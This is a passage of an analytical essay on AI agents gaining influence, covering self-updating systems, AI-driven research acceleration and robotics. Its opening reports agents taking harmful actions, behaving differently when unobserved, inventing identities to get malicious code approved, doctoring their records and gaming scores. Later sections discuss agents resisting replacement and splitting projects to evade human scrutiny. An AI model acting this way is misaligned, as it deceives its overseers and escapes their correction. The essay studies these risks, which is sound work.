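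"Rogue" is still a poor word, because it suggests that the agents had turned against their developers and blurs the difference between a rejected sub-goal and a final goal of the agent's own. The difference matters because clearer instructions, solvable tasks and better training should help if an agent is pursuing its task recklessly, whereas an agent with a final goal of its own might follow instructions only while doing so served that goal.

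Most of the evidence points to recklessness. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and the effect of the scope reminders is hard to explain if the models had a hidden agenda. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, although it looked only for signs of internet access. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

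More troublingly, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic's finding that its models hadn't concealed anything also doesn't cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Techdirt quotes the institute's account of an agent that invented human identities to get malicious code approved, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. An agent might do this to finish its task, but concealment makes it harder to discover the agent's goals.

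The OpenAI agents are harder to classify because it isn't clear what their final goal was. OpenAI wanted to measure whether they could use a particular weakness, while the agents pursued a passing score. If the score was only a means of completing the task, cheating was a rejected sub-goal. If training had taught them to value scores for their own sake, they had a final goal that OpenAI hadn't chosen, like the agent that collected keys. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents a task in which cheating would raise the score but plainly defeat the user's purpose, and checking whether they still cheated when nobody had asked for a score. If agents pursued the same aim across many unrelated tasks, that would be stronger evidence of a final goal than any single incident.

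Chai and Railton note that people still set most AI systems' final goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. But they see nothing in the nature of agency that requires this division. Humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, which helps them adapt when circumstances change. Developers might one day want the same flexibility in an agent that has to work for months without new instructions.

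## Self-updating: agents that change themselves and build their successors

An agent that works for months without new instructions also has to learn from experience. The language models inside most agents can't do this alone, because their weights don't change after training. An agent that makes a mistake on Monday will probably repeat it on Tuesday unless something else has changed.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes such a change in general terms. At stage *n*, an agent has model weights θ and a stored state *s*, which is whatever its scaffold keeps from one task to the next. Experience *e*, such as a failed attempt and the feedback on it, goes into an update *U*:

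(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The update can change the stored state, the weights or both. AI can also help build a new model, which replaces θ rather than adjusting it.

### Notes and memory

The easiest way for an agent to change itself is to keep notes, which doesn't require changing the model. After a task, the model writes a short note and the scaffold saves it. When a similar task comes up, the scaffold searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's input.

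*Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights could learn from feedback in their ordinary work, and that their stored experience remained useful when a different model used it. An organisation can therefore give one agent's lessons to all its other agents, whereas an experienced employee has to teach each new colleague.

People can read, correct and delete notes, which makes this the easiest kind of self-updating to supervise, but it only works well if the model makes good use of what the scaffold retrieves. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning through the model's input with learning through its weights. Its results suggest that training on tasks with checkable answers can improve how agents use stored experience, so the two methods may work best together.

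### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent that writes software can also edit its own scaffold. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it had proved that the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version was not possible until powerful language model agents arrived.

The main obstacle was proving in advance that a change would help. A new testing tool, for example, might help one coding agent and confuse another, and nobody can prove which will happen. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes by experiment instead of requiring proof.

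1. It starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. It picks an agent from the archive to modify. High scorers with few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on the benchmark. It adds the version to the archive if it can still edit code and discards it otherwise.
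5. The system returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

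For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Its scores rose at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the better coding agents were also better at improving agents. The archive also helped, since a system that kept only its latest version did worse overall. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents.

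The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

These were large gains for a run of about two weeks, but people had set narrow limits on what could change. The model's weights stayed the same, and the agents couldn't alter the benchmark or the rule for choosing which agent to modify. Later systems loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to improve themselves.

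### Training on self-made data

A better scaffold doesn't add to what the model knows. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write the training data for changing its own weights. They compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam to make them easier to learn from. Their method, SEAL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it, and software then trains it on both. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the researchers use its score to train the model to write more useful lists.

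They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

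Training on the passage alone barely helped. The small model did slightly better with study material it had learned to write itself than with material from a much larger model.

In a second test, a model chose the settings and data transformations for its own training on grid puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose them. The test used only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with suitable training. With the best settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

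SEAL also showed why agents don't yet learn this way continuously. When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds, and scoring the result required ready-made questions, which an agent at work seldom has.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. Such a procedure could gather training data, change the scaffold or do both, but both papers restricted the model to producing training data and settings.

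### Building the next model

AI companies make their largest improvements by training new models, and agents now do much of that work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and that a typical engineer there adds eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

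An increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that it still implies at least a doubling of researchers' output from coding agents alone, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. A researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for computing power, or may pick the wrong idea to test.

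### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this makes models improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. The team didn't try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

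METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress in one.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

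METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

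In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how staff could be that much faster even if overall progress only doubled.

- Progress comes from better methods as well as from more training compute, and growth in compute hasn't sped up. Better methods must therefore arrive more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now arrive three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
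- Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Brinsa gives an example of such an omission. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, while the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said that the true figure could plausibly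 be higher.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. This explanation would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It would be harder to maintain if Anthropic's pace kept rising through 2027, or if OpenAI's models, which agents also help build, sped up a second time.

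METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

### When the feedback loop speeds up

If AI did all the research, better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

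Let *A* be the amount of research that AI does each month, which also serves as the measure of its capability, and let *E* be all the research done so far. Let *r* be the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of *E*. In suitable units:

A = E^r

To double *A*, AI must multiply *E* by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But AI now works twice as fast, so:

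length of the next doubling = length of the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work at twice the speed, and so 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the lengths in months are:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 |
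| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 |

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1. If *r* stayed at 2, there would be infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and the important question is how far AI would advance before then.

The formula assumes that a thousand agents accomplish a thousand times as much as one. If they partly duplicate each other's work, *r* has to be higher for progress to accelerate.

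It also leaves out computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies total research effort by only √2, or 1.41. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the work goes 1.41 times as fast, so every doubling takes 12 months and progress does not accelerate. It would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends as much on the role of computing power as on *r*.

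### How forecasters read the evidence

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each.

Better models appear to increase research labour much more than Davidson had thought, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in useful labour.

Davidson changed his mind least about the link from labour to total research effort, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It is consistent with the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, which more labour can't replace. METR saw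 no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier, so the link from research effort to better models looks a little stronger. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should raise their estimate of this link instead, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. This reasoning applies to nostalgebraist's explanation. But one very productive idea, such as reasoning training, can double the pace for a year or two without making later ideas easier to find.

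In the formula, the first and last links determine *r*, and the middle one determines how much of the extra labour counts. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is nearer than he had believed and that an accelerating loop is more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher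 before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. But anything from 1.3 to 3 in place of 2 would not surprise METR, and the same calculation then gives an AI-driven speed-up of between 1.2, which would be much less remarkable, and 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues base their forecast on several extrapolations, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These are less independent than they look, because METR's report was the biggest reason for the change and several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. Before the report, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%. This miss could mean that progress is faster than the group had thought, that the model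 is wrong or that the measurement is off. The group considers errors in its model at length but could not reach firm conclusions.

The forecast shouldn't be dismissed on these grounds, since extending the recent trend without further acceleration also leads them to the end of 2027. But the forecast assumes that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to choosing research directions, where current models are weakest.

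### Is the successor the same agent?

Yang and Zhai's claim is about agents that update themselves. If an agent helps train a new model that then replaces it, one could say either that the agent has updated itself or that it has built something else.

There is no obvious test for whether an agent that has changed is still the same agent. One that adds a note to its memory surely is. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its model but replaced much of the scaffold, the code around the model, so it was one agent throughout its run if the weights define an agent, and dozens if the scaffold does. The agents in *Learning on the Job* could swap one model for another and keep their experience. A new model from Anthropic has different weights from the last one and may have a different scaffold and no shared memory, so it is more like a successor than an updated version of the same agent.

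For the broadest version of the claim, that AI agents as a group could come to rival humanity's influence, it doesn't matter whether they do so as one long-lived agent or as twenty generations of short-lived ones.

It matters more for the influence of any single agent. If an agent chooses training data that makes its successor favour certain suppliers for years, then under the counterfactual definition the first agent influences all those purchases, because different data would have led to different purchases. This is true even if the successor is a separate agent, much as parents influence what their children do. But if people replace every agent within months and choose the successor's training themselves, no single agent has much time to build up influence.

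The answer also affects an agent's incentives. An agent that cared about its own survival might resist replacement. One that cared only about some goal in the world would have no reason to resist a successor that shared the goal, but it would have a reason to make sure that its successor did.

### How self-updating adds to influence

Self-updating makes agents better at their work, so people have reason to give them longer tasks and more authority. It also lets copies of an agent share what they learn. If a thousand copies each learn one useful lesson a day and share it, every copy gains a thousand lessons a day. Mistaken lessons spread just as quickly. Either way, sharing makes the copies' choices more alike, which adds to their combined effect.

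Engineers now choose what a model learns and which behaviour to reward, and these choices influence everything the model later does. As AI takes over this work, it also gains some of that influence. It gained very little in the systems of 2025, because Zhang's and Zweiger's teams had fixed the measure of success in advance and an agent could change only how it pursued a high score.

Much the same seems true at Anthropic, where AI does a growing share of the research but people still direct it. While they do, faster progress mainly increases the company's influence. AI would gain influence of its own if it chose the next model's abilities and values and nobody checked the choice. That would be independent decision-making as well as self-updating.

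### Safety tests that go out of date

Companies usually test a model's safety before releasing it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each benchmark report, security review and outside approval covers one specific set of weights, so none of them strictly applies if the weights change after release. According to the paper, this loss of certification is a bigger obstacle to learning after release than the cost of computing. The paper proposes keeping a model's updates within limits that leave the released file unchanged. But a model that has learned something will answer some questions differently, so old tests might not describe its behaviour even if the file is identical.

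An agent's notes can cause the same problem without any change to its weights. Testers typically examine an agent when its memory is empty. After six months at a company, the agent might have notes that include a colleague's advice to skip a slow approval step, and no test before release would have covered an agent with that note.

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify bad behaviour from one generation to the next if the benchmark doesn't capture everything people want from an agent. For example, a version that ignored some safety checks might finish more tasks, score higher and have more descendants. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which they ran in isolation, and they recorded every change so that people could trace its origin.

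Retesting after every update would help only if tests take less time than the gap between updates. Otherwise, no result describes the version in use. This is already difficult with ordinary model releases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, METR had examined a newer model, Mythos 5.2. If the pace of progress doubled, the sixteen weeks between those dates would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

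## Embodiment: acting on the physical world

Software can't move physical objects by itself, however quickly it improves. To affect the physical world, an agent can control its own robot, such as a humanoid in a factory, or machines already connected to a network, such as cars, drones or laboratory equipment. It can also pay or persuade people to do the work, which is called mediated action.

Controlling robots or connected machines counts as embodiment. Mediated action doesn't, because a person stands between the agent and the result and can refuse.

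### One program, many drones

Yang and Zhai argue that several identical reconnaissance drones with one central decision-making unit are one agent, because the drones are only sensors for the system that makes the decisions. They add that AI agents are "not constrained by physical embodiment". This seems to conflict with a forecast that depends on embodiment, but the two are compatible if the phrase means that an agent need not have exactly one body.

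The fleet barely meets the definition of embodiment. The program receives the drones' images and controls their motors, but a reconnaissance drone moves nothing except itself. A network of fixed cameras would not meet the definition because it moves nothing.

The number of agents depends on where decisions happen. Suppose fifty search drones lose radio contact with the central program that directs them. If they all land and wait, the central program was the only agent, but if each carries a model that can continue the search alone, there are now fifty. Real systems may combine the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes both a model that runs on the robot without an internet connection and a planner that lets different types of robot work as a team.

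A program that controls fifty drones can lose one and keep most of its ability to act on the physical world. But a fault in the program affects every drone at once, and shutting down the central computer may stop the whole fleet.

### How a robot model works

Most robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed or follow a human operator's remote control. A vision-language-action model (VLA) lets a robot respond to new instructions by using a neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these commands as a special type of language, which explains why methods from language models also work for VLAs.

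In one of Parada's examples, someone asks a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. A planning model reads the instruction, examines the images of the room and splits the job into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
2. The VLA receives the current step, the latest images and the positions of the robot's joints.
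3. It outputs the next short series of movements, for example a target angle for each joint.
4. The robot makes these movements, the cameras take new images, and the VLA runs again.
5. The planning model tracks progress and either moves to the next step or has the robot try again.

A task of several minutes can involve hundreds of decisions.

The simplest way to train a VLA is imitation. People operate robots by remote control while software records what the cameras saw and how the robot moved. If *o* is an observation, *ℓ* an instruction and *a* the movement that the operator chose, training adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise:

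Σ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

Here π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the model assigns to the operator's movement, and the sum is over all recorded moments. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognise a watering can before it has controlled a robot arm.

A robot trained by imitation can make a small error that leaves it in a position no operator was ever in, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Training on recordings of mistakes and recoveries helps, but it could also teach the robot to make the mistakes. The American robotics company Physical Intelligence addresses this in *π0.7* (2026) by labelling each recording with its speed and quality and training the model on good and bad attempts together. When the robot is in use, its prompt asks for fast, high-quality movement and can include a computer-generated picture of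 how the scene should look at the end of the current step.

The supply of recordings is a serious limit. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but most robot data has to be recorded specifically for training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements. The start-up Generalist had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, according to Li's *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026). One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to record that much.

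A fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would produce 500,000 hours of training data in five days. The data shortage could therefore ease quickly once robots are useful enough to sell in large numbers, although robots that all sort the same parts would learn little about different tasks, such as kitchen work.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that in trials at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers 96% of the time. The trials were a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the production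 line.

Progress in laboratory tests has been uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares the new model with an earlier one. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and placing it on a table, but only from 0% to 52% for using a brush and dustpan.

Robots have also begun to combine skills in ways nobody taught them directly. Physical Intelligence asked a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given one instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching, and after several coaching sessions the company could train a planner to supply the steps. The researchers searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of a robot closing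 an air fryer and some footage of a different robot.

Part of the skill came from people, because success depended heavily on how they worded the instructions. BusinessGhana reports that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions.

In another test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder reports an 80% success rate. According to Physical Intelligence, this matched human operators who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience but had never folded laundry with those arms.

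Generalist's GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its weights. Li also describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

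These are the companies' own demonstrations, and benchmark results are weaker. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, which was 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, on benchmark tasks outside its training data, and the model succeeded 24% of the time. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which uses real robots, overall success on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 23% to 34% per run. The robot usually succeeded at putting bread on a plate but failed every time at a task that required adding pepper a set number of times.

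Rewording an instruction can lower a robot's performance even when the meaning stays the same. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that paraphrased instructions cut the π0.5 model's success with two-armed robots by 64% relative to the original wording. An older model, ACT, was almost unaffected, probably because it didn't use the instructions at all.

The gap between these benchmarks and the demonstrations partly reflects newer models and partly reflects easier tasks. The 96% at Mercedes is for one job with one kind of part, so it doesn't imply that the same robot could work in an unfamiliar kitchen. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, calls true dexterity a distant goal and says that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently. GEN-1.5's one-shot learning is only partly a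 counterexample, because Generalist describes the demonstration as reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

### The other 4%

智东西 quotes an online commenter who pointed out that, on an assembly line, the remaining 4% is what matters. Suppose a product needs 20 brackets and the robot has an independent 96% chance of handling each one correctly. The chance that all 20 are right is:

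0.96^20 ≈ 0.44

To get 99% of the sets right, the robot would need a success rate of 99.95% per bracket, or about one error in 2,000. Its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 80.

A factory doesn't have to wait for that if people can correct the failures. If a robot handles 100 brackets an hour and fails with four of them, and a remote operator needs one minute to fix each failure, one operator can look after up to 15 robots. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer that already uses a similar arrangement, with order-packing robots that are improving with each new model but still rely on a remote intervention team.

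Robots can therefore replace a lot of labour well before they can operate without people. Until then, most of them would soon stop if their operators stopped working.

Failures are more serious when they can injure someone. Parada says that DeepMind's planning model can detect people nearby and stop the robot if anyone comes too close. People could also misuse robots deliberately. 凤凰网科技 describes a DeepMind test in which dangerous requests to robots are disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for the earlier robot planner. At those rates, 180 of every 1,000 such requests would get past the older model, and five would get past the newer one.

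### Machines that are already connected

Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. By contrast, the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in factories in 2024. An agent that gains control of existing machines can act on the physical world without waiting for new robots to be built.

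Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported more than 14 million trips in 2025. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. This is much better than any robot model's record in a kitchen. But Waymo and its predecessor at Google had worked on this single task since 2009, and the cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for.

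Automated laboratories give agents a more varied set of tools. In an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, GPT-5 designed tests of more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Robots ran the tests, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next round. The best mixture cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

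Existing machines limit what an agent can do with them. The system that controls the cooling in Google's data centres could overheat the servers, but it couldn't replace a broken pump. The main attraction of a humanoid is that it could in principle use any tool made for people. But AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* disputes that humanoids suit advanced manufacturing. A factory of specialised machines might need hardly any work done by hand, in which case counting humanoids would badly underestimate how much of the physical world AI controls.

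### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A hundred thousand robots working 6,000 hours a year would do the work of about 300,000 people who each work 2,000 hours. This would barely register in the world economy. A billion such robots would work almost as many hours as all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Going from one to the other means multiplying the stock by 10,000:

log₂(1,000,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

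| Time for the stock to double | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|
| One year | 13.3 years |
| Three months | 3.3 years |
| One week | 13.3 weeks |

The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. Beginning with a million robots instead of 100,000 would save only 3.3 doublings.

The last doubling, from 500 million robots to a billion, would require building as many robots as already existed. If each contained 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, the new robots would need 1.5 million tonnes of them, several times the world's current annual output. Running a billion robots at an average of 500 watts would take about 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, around a seventh of what the world generates now. Supplying that electricity would require many new power stations, but the magnets would be a bigger obstacle unless designers find a substitute.

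### Robots that build robots

Human workers couldn't sustain quarterly doublings for long, because their number doesn't double every three months. The argument for such growth is that robots would build the next robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar called this the "industrial explosion" in a 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, and their argument has three stages.

At first, AI directs human workers. Expert guidance through a headset could let inexperienced people do more skilled work, and better planning could keep factories busier. Davidson and Hadshar thought this might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, they estimated the number of robots and factories could double about once a year. Finally, very small machines could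 build things from individual atoms or molecules and copy themselves in days or weeks.

A simple model shows what the second stage requires. Let *h* be the hours a robot works each year and *c* the robot-hours needed to make another robot, including its share of the mines, factories and power stations behind it. Let *f* be the share of robots' working time spent on this and *d* the rate at which robots wear out. Then:

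growth rate = f × h / c − d

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate

Suppose *h* and *c* are both 6,000 hours and *d* is 0.2, so robots last about five years. If all of them work on expansion, the stock doubles in about 10 months. If half of them do other jobs, doubling takes 2.3 years. Halving *c* through better designs would then bring the doubling time back to 10 months. Doubling every week would require *c* to fall to about 166 hours, even if every robot worked on expansion.

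In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and argue that the feedback loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. A good reason to think so is that two identical factories can make twice as much as one if they have enough materials, whereas two identical research teams may have the same idea. Industry can therefore expand without new discoveries, and discoveries would speed it up further.

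But *c* covers a very long chain of production. Robots that could assemble other robots would still need chips, bearings and motors, and if machines did 95% of the work, the remaining 5% would soon limit how fast robots could be made. Some bacteria can divide in less than half an hour, but they assemble themselves from molecules in their surroundings, whereas a robot needs metals from several continents.

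Davidson and MacAskill acknowledge that limits on natural resources would eventually stop the growth, but permits could slow it much earlier. A two-year wait for permission to open a mine matters little when industry takes decades to double, but it would span eight doublings if industry doubled every quarter. Faster robots wouldn't shorten the wait unless governments changed the rules. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, and the ability to override local objections could be part of it.

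Such a country could quickly overtake all the others. If it began with a tenth of world industrial output and doubled its output every year while theirs stayed constant, it would match their combined output in just over three years. This would give the country great influence, but how much of that influence belonged to its AI agents would depend on who decided what the factories made.

### Borrowed hands

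The first stage of the industrial explosion doesn't need robots, which is a strong argument that an agent can have great influence without a body. Generals and heads of government rarely do the physical work their decisions set in motion. An agent with money could similarly hire builders, drivers and laboratory technicians, and there are billions of people able to do physical work, compared with only thousands of humanoid robots.

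Anthropic tried a very small version of this in 2025, when it let Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the products and set the prices, and it could email a partner company, Andon Labs, to ask for people to restock the shelves at an hourly rate. The shop lost money for reasons unrelated to Claude's lack of a body, such as selling some goods below cost.

People are also better than robots at unfamiliar work. An agent that needed an air fryer loaded in an unfamiliar kitchen would do better to hire a person than to send a robot, and it wouldn't have to spend half an hour wording the instructions.

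One reason an AI agent might need a body is that the people it hires can refuse a job, ask what it is for, tell a journalist about it or go on strike. The agent could avoid some of this by splitting a project into parts that each look harmless, as criminals sometimes do, but a large project would involve many people, any of whom might become suspicious. Hired workers are also slower than software and can't work 6,000 hours a year.

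Workers' ability to refuse matters most when an AI agent wants something that people broadly oppose. Without robots, the agent would depend on workers who could stop supplying its data centres with electricity, spare parts and new chips. Robots that did all of those jobs would remove that check, even if they never hurt anyone. A popular agent would gain little except speed from owning robots, because it could already redirect a whole economy through willing workers.

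A body therefore seems unnecessary for influence on the scale of a powerful person or company, but much more important for influence that people can't withdraw. One way to track the difference is to estimate how long the machines an agent depends on would keep running without human help. Waymo's taxis, which need people to clean and repair them, would probably last days. Machines would last years only if robots could maintain the power grid and the chip factories as well as themselves.

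## Money, computing power, legal standing and numbers

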